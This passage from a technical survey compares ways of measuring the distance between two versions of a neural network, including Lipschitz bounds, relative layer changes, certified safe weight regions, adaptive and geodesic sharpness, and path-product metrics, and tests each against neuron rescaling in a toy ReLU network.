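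Another option is to forbid large weights. *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (2026) gives a bound that assumes every parameter lies between −1 and 1 and every input between 0 and 1. The bound's constant is the number of weight matrices times the product of (width + 1) over all layers except the output. This constant depends only on the architecture, so the same guarantee applies to every rescaled copy that satisfies the restriction. The drawback is that the constant is larger, because the bound has to cover networks in which every weight is as large as 1.

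| Guarantee for three layers of width 100 | Constant | Largest weight change for an output change of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equation 2, R = 2 | 363,600 | 0.000000275 |
| Equation 2 after the rescaling, R = 20 | 36,360,000 | 0.00000000275 |
| No biases, separate norms 2, 2, 2 | 120,000 | 0.00000083 |
| No biases, separate norms 20, 0.2, 2 | 444,000 | 0.00000023 |
| All parameters between −1 and 1 | 3,090,903 | 0.000000032 |

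All of these guarantees are true, and the best argument for the fixed-model view is that a Lipschitz bound stays true even when rescaling makes it useless. If a conversion tool rescales the deployed weights, the guarantee no longer applies and someone has to retest the model unnecessarily. That is a much less serious error than approving a model whose behavior has changed.

### Changes relative to the size of a layer

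In the toy network, adding 0.1 to v increases v by 10 percent at (1, 1) and by 1,000 percent at (100, 0.01), and f(1) rises by the same percentages. This suggests measuring each change relative to the size of the weights it alters.

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, do this layer by layer for ReLU networks without biases. Let Mₖ be the matrix of layer k, ΔMₖ its change, and ‖·‖ the spectral norm, which is the operator norm for ordinary Euclidean length. If no layer changes by more than 1/L of its own norm, then for inputs of length at most B,

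output change ≤ e·B·(‖M₁‖···‖M_L‖)·(‖ΔM₁‖/‖M₁‖ + ... + ‖ΔM_L‖/‖M_L‖),

where e is about 2.718. The proof follows the signal through the layers as before. Each layer can now be up to (1 + 1/L) times as large as it was, and (1 + 1/L)^L is always less than e. For three layers of norm 2 and inputs of length 1, changing every layer by 0.1 percent of its norm moves the output by at most 2.718 · 8 · 0.003, or about 0.065.

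The bound is jointly invariant under layer-wise rescaling, so it avoids the problem with equation 2. Multiplying the first layer by 10 and dividing the second by 10 in both versions of the network leaves each ratio and the product of the norms unchanged. Neyshabur and colleagues use this invariance in their proof, where they first rebalance the network so that all layers have equal norm.

But the bound can change under neuron-wise rescaling, even when both versions are rescaled in the same way. Consider a network with two hidden neurons that computes max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), with all its nonzero weights equal to 1. Adding 0.01 to the second neuron's outgoing weight changes the output by 0.01·max(0, x₂), and the bound is 0.027B. Now suppose that, in both versions, the first neuron's incoming weight is multiplied by 100 and its outgoing weight is divided by 100. This leaves the second neuron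 and the output change as they were, but it raises the first layer's norm from 1 to 100 and the bound to 2.7B.

Using the relative change alone as the distance, without the product of norms, creates a worse problem. Doubling the second neuron's incoming weight changes the first layer by 100 percent before the rescaling and by 1 percent after it. A rule that no layer may change by more than 1 percent would therefore block the update before the rescaling and allow the same update after it. The relative change is also large between a network and its own rescaled copy. Going from (1, 1) to (100, 0.01) changes u by 9,900 percent and v by 99 percent, far outside the range the lemma covers. A bound based on products of weights along paths through the network avoids these failures.

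Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, allow changes of any size and measure the output change relative to the output too. For the simplest case, f(x) = abx, they show that

|change in f(x)|/|f(x)| ≤ (1 + |Δa|/|a|)(1 + |Δb|/|b|) − 1.

For a network of L layers, the expression has L such factors, one per layer, instead of two, and it uses Frobenius norms (the Euclidean norm of all a matrix's entries) instead of absolute values. If every layer changes by 10 percent, the expression is 0.21 for two layers and 3.6 for sixteen. Modest changes in every layer can therefore cause large errors in a deep network's output.

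The theorem also multiplies this expression by (κ²β/α)^L. The activation multiplies the size of its input by at least α and at most β, and κ limits the condition numbers of the matrices and of their changes. A matrix's condition number is the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. With κ = 10 and α = β, the extra factor is a million for three layers. In the network with two hidden neurons, rescaling the first one raises the first layer's condition number from 1 to 100. A low-rank update such as LoRA's leaves some directions unchanged, so its condition number is infinite and the theorem gives no limit. The theorem does not strictly cover ReLU networks either, as Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge, because a ReLU can turn a nonzero input into zero, and a change relative to a zero output is undefined. For their practical method, they set α = β = ½ and κ = 1 and apply the product formula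 to the gradient of the loss, which they present as a modelling assumption, not a theorem.

Their experiments suggest that the assumption holds at least partly for trained networks. They trained a two-layer network and a sixteen-layer network to classify handwritten digits, froze each at ten points in training, and moved all its weights along the gradient by varying relative amounts. The loss and the gradient grew almost exponentially with the size of the move in the deep network, and much more mildly in the shallow one. They also built an optimizer that changes every layer by a fixed percentage of its norm at each step. A setting of 1 percent worked best on all four of their benchmarks, which included a transformer, whereas the best step setting for ordinary gradient descent ranged from 0.01 to 1. So relative change seems to be a more uniform unit than absolute change across the networks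 people train in practice. But these results are evidence about how to train networks, and they give no limit on how far a given model's outputs have moved.

### Computing a safe region for one model

All of these formulas reduce a network to a few norms and discard nearly everything else known about it. Another approach is to start from the actual weights and compute a region around them in which some property holds. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) do this in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, which is probably the strongest current version of the fixed-model view. They choose a property, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task, and search for the largest region of weight space, often a box, in which every setting of the weights provably has that property. To check a whole box at once, they pass ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers. Any training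 method can then produce an update, and if the new weights fall outside the region, they move them back inside.

Because each weight has its own allowed range, the box can adapt to a rescaled network. Around the toy setting (1, 1), the largest box that keeps f(1) within 0.1 allows both weights to change by about 0.0488. Around (100, 0.01), it allows changes of about 4.88 in u and 0.000488 in v. The second box is the first one rescaled, and it contains the same functions. A single radius for all weights would have excluded nearly all of the allowed range for u. The box is still specific to one copy, however, and the setting (1, 1) lies far outside the box around (100, 0.01).

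*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the method to agents trained by reinforcement learning. An engineer labels which actions are unsafe in which situations, and the box contains only settings that choose a safe action in every situation where an unsafe one exists. The paper compares this method with elastic weight consolidation, a common method that penalizes moving weights away from their old values, more heavily for weights that matter more. A large enough reward can outweigh any such penalty. In the paper's grid-world experiments, agents trained with penalties of this kind forgot how to act safely on the original task, while the clipped agents provably did not.

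The method scales poorly with depth. Anisimov and colleagues note that the computed ranges become looser with each layer, which shrinks the region one can certify. Tighter methods take more computation. The guarantee also covers only the chosen property, so a region certified for accuracy on an earlier task can include models that give different answers on everything else. When the property concerns a whole population of inputs, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues can certify it only with high probability, because they work from a finite sample.

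### What stating the metric settles

A certified region is a set of weights written in particular coordinates, but it should remain valid in other coordinates if the metric is converted too. Kristiadi and colleagues argue that this conversion always preserves invariance. People forget to convert the metric because for Euclidean distance it is the identity matrix, which they leave out of their formulas.

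Their main example is sharpness. The usual measures use the determinant or eigenvalues of the Hessian H, which depend on the coordinates, unlike those of G⁻¹H, where G is the metric. In the coordinates s = ln u and t = ln v, the toy network's loss is ½(e^(s+t) − 1)², and the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian is 2 wherever uv = 1. The points (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) therefore appear equally sharp, although their sharpness differs greatly in the original coordinates. When the Euclidean metric is also converted to the new coordinates, the largest eigenvalue of G⁻¹H is u² + v², just as in the original ones.

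Changing coordinates does not undermine the argument for a fixed model. If a ball of radius 0.001 around the reference model is safe, the networks in it are still safe in any other coordinates, though the region they occupy may have a different shape.

The two copies still differ in sharpness. One could make them match by choosing the identity in the logarithmic coordinates as the true metric. If that metric is converted properly, the sharpness is 2 at both settings in every coordinate system. This choice is as legitimate as the Euclidean one, because the framework accepts any positive-definite metric, meaning one that gives every direction a positive length. Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge this. They offer their rules as a guardrail for existing methods and make no claim about which metric is better.

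For behavior, the requirement of positive definiteness is itself an obstacle. Moving along an orbit doesn't change the function, so a metric that measured only behavior would have to give that direction a length of zero. In the toy network, a small step (du, dv) changes f(1) by v·du + u·dv, and the matrix of the corresponding squared length is

[ v²  uv ]
[ uv  u² ].

Its determinant is zero, so it is not an admissible metric on the weights. The Fisher metric, which measures how much a step changes the probabilities a model assigns to its outputs, has the same problem. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that it is singular for networks with more parameters than they need, meaning that it gives some directions zero length. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small multiple of the identity matrix. In the toy network, adding even 0.01 times the identity puts (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) at least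 9.9 apart. The damped metric is valid, but Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge that it no longer measures only behavior.

### When only the last layer changes

Parameter distance works best when an update changes only a final linear layer and leaves everything before it frozen. Let φ(x) be the feature vector, the list of numbers that the frozen part of the network produces from an input x, and let the output be w·φ(x). Changing w by Δw changes the output by exactly Δw·φ(x), so

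output change ≤ ‖Δw‖·‖φ(x)‖.

The two sides of the bound are equal when Δw and φ(x) point in the same or opposite directions. The bound holds for changes of any size and doesn't depend on depth or the size of w. It also covers a bias, which can be treated as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1.

Freezing the features also removes the ambiguity that rescaling causes, because a neuron's incoming weights can no longer adjust to offset a change in its outgoing ones. Two different settings of w compute the same function only if Δw·φ(x) is zero for every input, which happens when the features are redundant, as when two neurons always have the same value.

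Many language models are well suited to this because they apply RMSNorm just before the final matrix, which turns the features into a score for each possible next token. Once RMSNorm's gains are folded into that matrix, the feature vector always has length √d or very slightly less, where d is its number of entries. For d = 4,096 the length is 64, whatever the prompt. A token's score therefore changes by less than 0.1 if its row of the matrix changes by less than 0.1/64, or about 0.0016, in Euclidean length. This bound holds even for prompts that nobody has tested. It fails if the model also uses the matrix to encode its input tokens, as some do, because the update then changes the features too.

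Even here, Euclidean distance can be a poor guide to the typical change. If one feature is usually around 10 and another around 0.1, changing the first one's weight by 1 moves the output by about 10, while the same change to the second one's weight moves it by about 0.1. The bound allows for a change of about 10 in both cases because it uses the length of the whole feature vector. If typical inputs are available, a better measure uses the matrix C, the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over those inputs. The average squared output change is exactly Δwᵀ·C·Δw. This metric measures behavioral change on those inputs and is the same for every w. If the developer rescales the features and adjusts w to match before freezing the features, C changes too, so the result stays the same.

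All this depends on the features staying frozen. If v is the only trainable weight in the toy network, the change in f(1) is exactly u·Δv, where u is a known constant. If u can change too, the change in f(1) has an extra term, (v + Δv)·Δu, and the effect of a step in either weight depends on the value of the other.

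## Sharpness measured relative to the weights

Rescaling individual neurons can alter bounds that measure a change relative to its whole layer. Dividing the change in each weight by that weight avoids this. In the toy network f(x) = v·max(0, ux), adding δ to v changes f(1) by uδ. In every rescaled copy with uv = 1, this equals δ/v, the relative change in v. Researchers developed this idea to fix sharpness measures, but it also gives a distance between two versions of a model.

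### Adaptive sharpness

In its ordinary form, sharpness is the maximum of

L(θ + ε) − L(θ) over all steps ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ,

where L is the loss on a training sample and ρ is a fixed radius. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a popular training method, looks for weights at which the highest loss in this region is low. For the toy loss ½(uv − 1)² and ρ = 0.1, ordinary sharpness is about 0.011 at (1, 1) and about 50 at (100, 0.01).

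When rescaling multiplies a weight by c, it divides the weight's diagonal entry in the Hessian by c², so the entry times the squared weight stays the same. This suggests measuring sharpness over a region whose width in each direction is proportional to the magnitude of the corresponding weight.

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, turn this into a general definition. Let A be a diagonal matrix of positive factors that rescales the weights without changing the loss, so that L(Aθ) = L(θ) for every θ. Assign an invertible matrix T(θ) to each weight setting. Its inverse is a normalization operator if, for every such A,

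T(Aθ)⁻¹A = T(θ)⁻¹.

Rescaling a step and then dividing it by the new weight sizes gives the same result as dividing the original step by the original weight sizes. Adaptive sharpness is the maximum of L(θ + ε) − L(θ) over all steps ε with ‖T(θ)⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ.

A change of variable proves the invariance. At the rescaled weights Aθ, we maximize L(Aθ + ε) over all ε with ‖T(Aθ)⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ. Substituting ε = Aε′ turns the loss into L(A(θ + ε′)), which equals L(θ + ε′). The constraint becomes ‖T(Aθ)⁻¹Aε′‖ ≤ ρ, which is the same as ‖T(θ)⁻¹ε′‖ ≤ ρ by the definition of T. This is the maximization at θ, so θ and Aθ have the same adaptive sharpness.

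The simplest T(θ) is the element-wise one, a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values. It meets the condition because A multiplies a weight and its absolute value by the same factor. In the toy network, let a and b be the relative changes in u and v. The region is a² + b² ≤ 0.01, and the new product is uv(1 + a)(1 + b) for either copy. The worst case is a = b = 0.0707, which moves (1, 1) to about (1.07, 1.07) and (100, 0.01) to about (107, 0.0107). The product is 1.146 at both points, so both copies have an adaptive sharpness of about 0.011.

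For convolutional layers, whose weights are grouped into filters, Kwon and colleagues also use a filter-wise operator, which divides each weight by the Euclidean length of its filter. This only partly cancels neuron-wise rescaling, although they present it as another way to do so. Rescaling one channel multiplies a whole filter by c, which the operator cancels. But it also divides one slice of every filter in the next layer by c, and the lengths of those filters don't shrink in proportion. Suppose a filter reads two channels with weights 3 and 4, so its length is 5. Dividing the first weight by 3 reduces the length to about 4.1, so the range for that weight shrinks by 18 percent when it should shrink by two thirds. The cancellation is exact only if all channels in a layer share one factor. Dividing by the norm of an entire layer fails for the same reason, and Kwon and colleagues exclude it.

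### The relative size of an update

The normalization operator also gives a distance. If θ is the reference model and θ′ is the updated one, the relative update distance is

D(θ, θ′) = ‖T(θ)⁻¹(θ′ − θ)‖.

With the element-wise operator, this is the square root of the sum of the squared relative changes. It is jointly invariant, because

D(Aθ, Aθ′) = ‖T(Aθ)⁻¹A(θ′ − θ)‖ = ‖T(θ)⁻¹(θ′ − θ)‖ = D(θ, θ′).

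The update from (1, 1) to (1, 2) and its rescaled version, from (100, 0.01) to (100, 0.02), both have a size of 1 relative to the weight that changes. Their Euclidean sizes are 1 and 0.01.

By definition, an update with a relative size of at most ρ raises the loss on the sample by at most the adaptive sharpness for that ρ. This guarantee is the same for every rescaled copy of the network, unlike one based on a Euclidean ball. Nobody can compute the maximum loss over the region exactly for a large network, so SAM replaces the loss with its linear approximation and takes a single step up the gradient ∇L. With a normalization operator and Euclidean length, this step is ρT²∇L/‖T∇L‖, where T stands for T(θ). The loss where the step ends may be well below the maximum, so the resulting estimate is not a guarantee. At an exact minimum the gradient is zero and the method gives no step. Even the exact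 maximum would only limit the loss on one sample, and a model can change many of its answers without raising that loss.

Relative distance is not invariant when the two networks are rescaled separately, whatever normalization operator is used. Since T(θ) is invertible, D(θ, Aθ) = ‖T(θ)⁻¹(Aθ − θ)‖ is positive whenever Aθ differs from θ. The relative distance from (1, 1) to (100, 0.01) is about 99, the same as the Euclidean distance, although the two networks compute the same function.

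Relative change also depends on the direction of comparison. Moving from (1, 1) to (1, 2) increases v by 100 percent, but moving back decreases it by only 50 percent. Comparing logarithms of the weights removes this asymmetry, but it still puts rescaled copies of a network far apart, and it fails when a weight changes sign.

### Where scaling each weight falls short

A weight of exactly zero makes the element-wise T(θ) impossible to invert. If we let the region have zero width in that direction, the weight can't move, so adaptive sharpness at (1, 0) would be zero for every ρ, even though adding 0.1 to v changes f(1) by 0.1. Weights close to zero can inflate the relative distance. If a neuron has incoming weights 1 and 0.0001 and training raises the second to 0.01, the relative distance is 99, but the neuron's weighted sum changes by less than 0.01 times the second input.

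Kwon and colleagues handle small weights by adding a constant η to every diagonal entry of T(θ), which they describe as a trade-off between adaptivity and stability. The constant breaks exact invariance to rescaling. With η = 0.01, the toy network's adaptive sharpness is still about 0.011 at (1, 1), but it is about 0.027 at (100, 0.01) and more than 50 at (10,000, 0.0001). Adaptive sharpness still mostly corrects for moderate rescalings. But once a weight is much smaller than η, the region's width in that direction stays close to ρη instead of shrinking with the weight, so further rescaling keeps raising the sharpness.

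The constant also appears in Kwon and colleagues' generalization theorem, which bounds the loss on new data by the highest training loss in the adaptive region plus a term that increases with ‖θ‖²/(η²ρ²). Rescaling (1, 1) to (100, 0.01) raises ‖θ‖² from 2 to about 10,000, so the bound differs between the two copies even if its first term is the same.

Biases need separate treatment. Rescaling a ReLU neuron multiplies its bias, so the region's width for that bias should be proportional to the bias's size. Other symmetries add to biases instead. For example, adding the same number to all the output biases of a classifier leaves its probabilities unchanged. Kwon and colleagues show that the width for a bias must be constant for sharpness to be unaffected by such shifts. Neither choice of width handles both symmetries, so they test their training method with each.

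Other transformations besides rescaling also preserve a network's function. For example, one can add two identical ReLU neurons with outgoing weights k and −k, whose contributions cancel. If their incoming weight is 1, changing each outgoing weight by one percent, to 1.01k and −0.99k, shifts f(1) by 0.02k. This shift can be arbitrarily large because k can be any number. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have very different adaptive sharpness.

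In attention, the matrix that can be moved between queries and keys without changing the scores may mix coordinates, and a diagonal operator cannot cancel this mixing. Consider a head of dimension two whose score is q₁k₁ + q₂k₂, where all four numbers are weights, and let the loss be ½(score − 1)². At q = k = (1, 0), element-wise adaptive sharpness for ρ = 0.1 is about 0.011. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives (0.707, 0.707) and leaves the score unchanged, but adaptive sharpness falls to about 0.005. This rotation is still possible with RoPE, which allows rotations within each plane. Ordinary sharpness stays the same because rotating the ball of allowed perturbations doesn't change it, so the correction for rescaling has introduced the sensitivity to rotation.

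### Scaling by neuron or by feature

Normalized flatness, which Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama proposed in 2020, sets the scale of perturbations by neuron instead of by individual weight. The range for each weight depends on the neurons it connects, so a weight of zero can still be perturbed, and rescaling neurons still doesn't change the measure. Kwon and colleagues object that the method requires a critical point, where the gradient of the loss is zero. This seriously restricts its use on a model that keeps learning, which is usually not at a critical point.

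Relative flatness, the measure of Petzka and colleagues, concerns a single layer. Let W be the layer's weight matrix and φ the vector of m features that enter it. For any m × m matrix M,

W(φ + Mφ) = (W + WM)φ,

so changing the features by Mφ has the same effect as changing the weights by WM. This weight change is automatically proportional to W. Now let M be a small number δ times a random orthogonal matrix, one that preserves lengths. At a minimum of the loss, the average rise is δ²κ/(2m), plus terms of order δ³, where

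κ = the sum over all pairs of rows s and t of ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩·Tr(Hₛₜ).

Here wₛ is row s of W, which holds the incoming weights of neuron s, and Hₛₜ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to rows s and t. Petzka and colleagues call κ relative flatness, although a larger value means a sharper minimum. For the input x = 1, both layers of the toy network have κ = u²v², which equals 1 at both (1, 1) and (100, 0.01).

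Multiplying the whole layer by c multiplies the inner products by c² and divides the second derivatives by c², so κ stays the same. It also stays the same if we rescale one of the neurons that the layer computes, but not if we rescale one that feeds into the layer. Suppose a layer has one output and two incoming weights of 1, each with a second derivative of 1. Then κ = (1 + 1)(1 + 1) = 4. Rescaling the first feature by 100 changes its weight to 0.01 and its second derivative to 10,000, and κ rises to about 10,000. Petzka and colleagues prevent this with a preprocessing step that divides every feature by its spread over the sample and multiplies its outgoing weights by the same number. They describe the spread as the variance, but the factors cancel only if it is the standard deviation.

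The theorem links κ to changes in the features, assuming that slight changes in the features don't change the correct label. It covers changes to other layers only insofar as they alter the features of the chosen layer.

### Measuring steps by the change in probabilities

Adaptive sharpness and relative flatness are designed around rescaling. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *A Reparametrization-Invariant Sharpness Measure Based on Information Geometry*, do not need to know in advance which symmetries a network has. They measure a step by how much it changes the model's predicted probabilities, using the Fisher matrix F. Their information-geometric sharpness is the average over the training examples of

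gᵀF⁺g,

where g is the gradient of the loss on one example and F⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of F. The pseudo-inverse inverts F in the directions where F is not zero and leaves out the rest. Nothing is lost, because a direction that changes none of the probabilities on the training data can't change the loss on them to first order.

To see the invariance, take any smooth, invertible transformation that leaves the outputs unchanged, and let J be its matrix of derivatives. If g′ and F′ are the gradient and the Fisher matrix at the new weights, the chain rule gives g = Jᵀg′ and F = JᵀF′J. When F is invertible,

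gᵀF⁻¹g = g′ᵀJ·J⁻¹F′⁻¹(Jᵀ)⁻¹·Jᵀg′ = g′ᵀF′⁻¹g′.

The result also holds for the pseudo-inverse F⁺ because g has no component in the directions that F⁺ maps to zero. It applies to matrix transformations of the attention weights that leave the network's output unchanged, as well as to rescaling.

The same algebra applies to a change of coordinates. Jang and colleagues criticize several rescaling-invariant measures, including relative flatness, for not also being invariant under such changes. They show that nonlinear changes of coordinates can greatly alter those measures, but only if one doesn't also convert the metric.

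The more serious problem is that information-geometric sharpness may depend on the weights only through the probabilities the model assigns to the correct labels. Suppose uv is the score of a two-class model, so that the correct class has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−uv)), or about 0.73 when uv = 1. For this single example, the sharpness is (1 − p)/p, or about 0.37 at both (1, 1) and (100, 0.01). The sharpness of a larger classifier also depends only on these probabilities if the gradients of all its class scores on all the training examples are linearly independent, which requires at least as many parameters as scores. It is then the sum of (1 − p)/p over the examples, where p is the probability of the correct label. This sum measures how well the model fits the training data and contains no information about how the outputs would respond to a change in the weights.

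Computing it exactly is also impractical for large networks, because F has a row and a column for every parameter. Jang and colleagues approximate F when they train image classifiers with their measure as a penalty.

### Geodesic sharpness

One can also keep a region around the weights but define it with a different metric. *Navigating Potholes with Geometry-Aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) describes two variants of SAM that do this. Fisher SAM replaces the ball with an ellipsoid based on the Fisher matrix, and Riemannian SAM allows any metric. In *Hide & Seek*, Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) choose metrics that respect the symmetries of attention, and they also replace straight steps with curved ones.

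They work in the quotient space, where each orbit counts as one point. At any weight setting, vertical directions run along the orbit and leave the function unchanged, while horizontal directions are perpendicular to them and lead to other orbits. The metric determines which directions are perpendicular. It must give corresponding steps the same length at every point of an orbit, so that a step in the quotient space has a definite length. The Euclidean metric does not, because rescaling moves the weights along an orbit but changes the lengths of corresponding steps.

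Da Silva and colleagues give two metrics that pass it, which for the toy network with positive weights are

du²/u² + dv²/v² and v²du² + u²dv².

These are the squared lengths of a small step (du, dv). We call the first the ratio metric, which is the Euclidean metric in the coordinates ln u and ln v. We call the second the product metric. Multiplying u and du by c while dividing v and dv by c changes neither. In both metrics, a horizontal step changes u and v by the same percentage.

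A geodesic is the counterpart of a straight line under a given metric. The geodesic ball of radius ρ consists of the endpoints of all geodesics that start at θ, have a horizontal initial velocity of length at most ρ, and run for one unit of time. Geodesic sharpness is the largest rise in the loss within this ball. If u and v both start growing at a relative rate B, the geodesics after time t are at

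(u·e^(Bt), v·e^(Bt)) in the ratio metric and (u√(1 + 2Bt), v√(1 + 2Bt)) in the product metric.

At t = 1, the product uv has grown by a factor of e^(2B) in the ratio metric and 1 + 2B in the product metric. For ρ = 0.1 and uv = 1, the largest allowed B is 0.0707 in both metrics. Geodesic sharpness is therefore about 0.0115 in the ratio metric and 0.0100 in the product metric, both at (1, 1) and at (100, 0.01).

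Adaptive sharpness is the first-order version of this measure. Under the ratio metric, the length of a step ε is ‖T(θ)⁻¹ε‖ with the element-wise operator, so replacing each geodesic with a straight step gives the region used by Kwon and colleagues, restricted to horizontal steps. To first order, this restriction makes no difference, because the vertical part of a short step doesn't change the loss. In the toy network, replacing e^B with 1 + B gives the same worst step as adaptive sharpness and the same value, 0.0107. Including the next term, B²/2, raises the value to 0.0115. In general, this second-order term reflects how the metric varies across weight settings.

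For attention, let G and H be two matrices that affect the output only through GHᵀ, such as the query and key matrices of a head without RoPE. The ratio metric becomes

Tr((GᵀG)⁻¹ΔGᵀΔG) + Tr((HᵀH)⁻¹ΔHᵀΔH),

so the matrix GᵀG takes the place of a squared weight. Replacing G with GS turns ΔG into ΔG·S and GᵀG into SᵀGᵀGS, and S cancels inside the trace. The same holds for H. This removes the sensitivity to mixing that a diagonal operator can't avoid. Da Silva and colleagues know of no exact formula for the geodesics here, so they use the second-order approximation. For the parts of a transformer that have only simpler symmetries, they use adaptive sharpness.

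Their metric requires GᵀG to be invertible, which trained weights don't guarantee, so they add a small multiple of the identity. Like η in adaptive sharpness, this breaks exact invariance, but they report that a small enough constant didn't affect their results.

### A distance between orbits

Da Silva and colleagues use the quotient space to define sharpness, but it also gives a distance between networks, which is the length of the shortest path between their orbits. This distance is separately invariant because it depends only on the orbits. Minimizing Euclidean distance over all copies could give zero for networks with different functions, since rescaling stretches Euclidean lengths. The ratio and product metrics avoid this problem in the toy network because rescaling preserves their lengths. The distance between two toy networks is |ln(uv) − ln(u′v′)|/√2 in the ratio metric and |uv −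 u′v′|/√2 in the product metric.

| From | To | Change in f(1) | Euclidean | Relative update | Ratio metric | Product metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (100, 0.01) | 0 | 99 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| (100, 0.01) | (100, 0.02) | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| (1, 1) | (100, 0.02) | 1 | 99 | 99 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| (10, 10) | (10, 10.1) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.71 |

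Both metrics are invariant, but their values differ by a factor of 100 for the last update, which raises f(1) from 100 to 101. The ratio metric measures the percentage change in the output, and the product metric measures the absolute change. Symmetry alone therefore isn't enough to choose between them. Da Silva and colleagues treat the choice as a technical one, like choosing a preconditioner for an optimizer (a rescaling of directions that speeds up training). But when we use a metric to judge a change in behavior, choosing one means deciding which changes matter.

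The product metric closely matches the output only in a network with one neuron. With two identical neurons, raising one outgoing weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the function unchanged. The metric still counts both changes, because the quotient removes only the symmetries built into it.

Dong and Cheng explain why the construction breaks down at such points. If two neurons respond to the same direction of input, weight can shift from one to the other without changing the function. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can change freely. Both cases add redundant directions that rescaling doesn't account for, so the quotient space no longer has one direction for each way the function can change. Wang and Wang find a well-behaved quotient for transformers too, but again only on a generic set of weights. The exceptions matter because people often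 prune neurons to make a network smaller. In the toy network, ln(uv) goes to negative infinity as v approaches zero, so under the ratio metric a network is infinitely far from any version of itself that has lost a neuron, however little that neuron contributed.

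## Comparing products of weights along paths

If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights have no effect on the output. In *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) used this observation to measure network size. They multiply the weights along each path from input to output and combine the results, so a large weight contributes little if only small weights follow it. The same products give a distance between two networks that ignores rescaling and, under one condition, limits how much a ReLU network's outputs can have changed. Unlike the ratio metric, this distance stays finite when a neuron is removed.

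### Path products

A path is a chain of connected neurons that ends at an output. If it starts at an input, its path product is the product of the weights on its connections. A path can also start at a later neuron, in which case the product includes that neuron's bias. We write Φ(θ) for the path vector, the list of all path products, which the literature calls the path-lifting. The path norm ‖Φ(θ)‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. The path metric between two networks with the same architecture is

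‖Φ(θ) − Φ(θ′)‖₁,

the sum of the absolute changes in all the path products.

Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, illustrate the idea with a single neuron with a bias, f(x) = v·max(0, ux + b). It has two path products, uv and bv. When the neuron is on, the output is uv·x + bv, and when it is off, the output is zero. In any ReLU network, each output is likewise a sum over the paths leading to it whose neurons are all on. A path that starts at an input contributes its product times that input, and a path that starts at a bias contributes just its product.

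Suppose we rescale a neuron by c. A path through the neuron uses exactly one of its incoming weights, which c multiplies, and exactly one of its outgoing weights, which c divides, so c cancels. The same happens on a path that starts with the neuron's bias. All other paths avoid the neuron and don't change. For any rescalings g and h, therefore,

‖Φ(gθ) − Φ(hθ′)‖₁ = ‖Φ(θ) − Φ(θ′)‖₁,

which makes the path metric separately invariant under rescaling. There is no need to search through copies or choose a standard form. The toy settings (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) both have the single path product 1, so the distance between them is zero. Deleting the neuron by setting v to zero moves either one a distance of 1.

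Rescaling is nearly the only change to the weights that leaves the path vector unchanged. In *Rank and computation of the pathlifting Jacobian of a DAG ReLU network*, Verbockhaven (2026) gives an elementary proof that, for almost all weights, exactly one independent direction per hidden neuron leaves the path vector unchanged to first order. A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons, 10 outputs and no biases has 79,400 weights and 100 such directions, which leaves 79,300 independent directions that change the path vector.

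Some changes to path products have no effect on the function. Take two hidden neurons that read the same input, with positive incoming weights and path products of 1 and 3. Swapping the neurons leaves the output at 4·max(0, x), but the path metric between the two versions is |1 − 3| + |3 − 1| = 4. Adding a pair of neurons with path products k and −k also leaves the output unchanged, because they cancel, but the path metric between this network and one where both neurons have zero weights is 2k. So a large path metric doesn't prove that behavior has changed.

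### A limit on the change in outputs

A small path metric does limit the change in behavior. The main theorem of Gonon and colleagues in their paper on path metrics concerns two ReLU networks θ and θ′ in which no weight or bias has changed sign, though some may have become zero or stopped being zero. For every input x,

‖f(θ, x) − f(θ′, x)‖₁ ≤ max(‖x‖∞, 1)·‖Φ(θ) − Φ(θ′)‖₁.

The 1 inside the maximum accounts for the biases, which act like weights on an extra input that always equals 1. The theorem also covers skip connections, batch normalization with fixed statistics, and max pooling, which passes on only the largest of a group of values. It therefore applies to standard image classifiers such as ResNets, whereas the older bound based on the largest weight change applies only to fully connected networks.

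In the toy network, adding 0.1 to v raises the path product from 1 to 1.1 at (1, 1) and from 1 to 11 at (100, 0.01). The parameter distance is 0.1 for both updates, but the path metric is 0.1 for the first and 10 for the second, exactly matching the changes in f(1).

The path metric also avoids the problem that rescaling individual neurons caused for bounds based on whole layers. In the network max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), adding 0.01 to the second neuron's outgoing weight gives a path metric of 0.01, whatever the scale of the first neuron. This again equals the change in the output for the input (0, 1).

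In larger networks the bound is usually not exact, but Gonon and colleagues prove that every architecture has some pair of networks and some input for which it is exact. They also show that, in fully connected networks without biases, the path metric is at most L·W²·R^(L−1) times the largest weight change, where R is now an upper bound on the sum of absolute weights in any row of a matrix. For inputs with an entry of size 1 or more, the path bound is therefore at least as good as the older one, and rescaling can make it better by an arbitrarily large factor.

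### A route between the two networks

The bound is easy to prove if the same neurons are on in both networks for a given input. The outputs are then sums over the same paths, so they can differ by at most the total change in the path products times the input's largest entry in absolute value.

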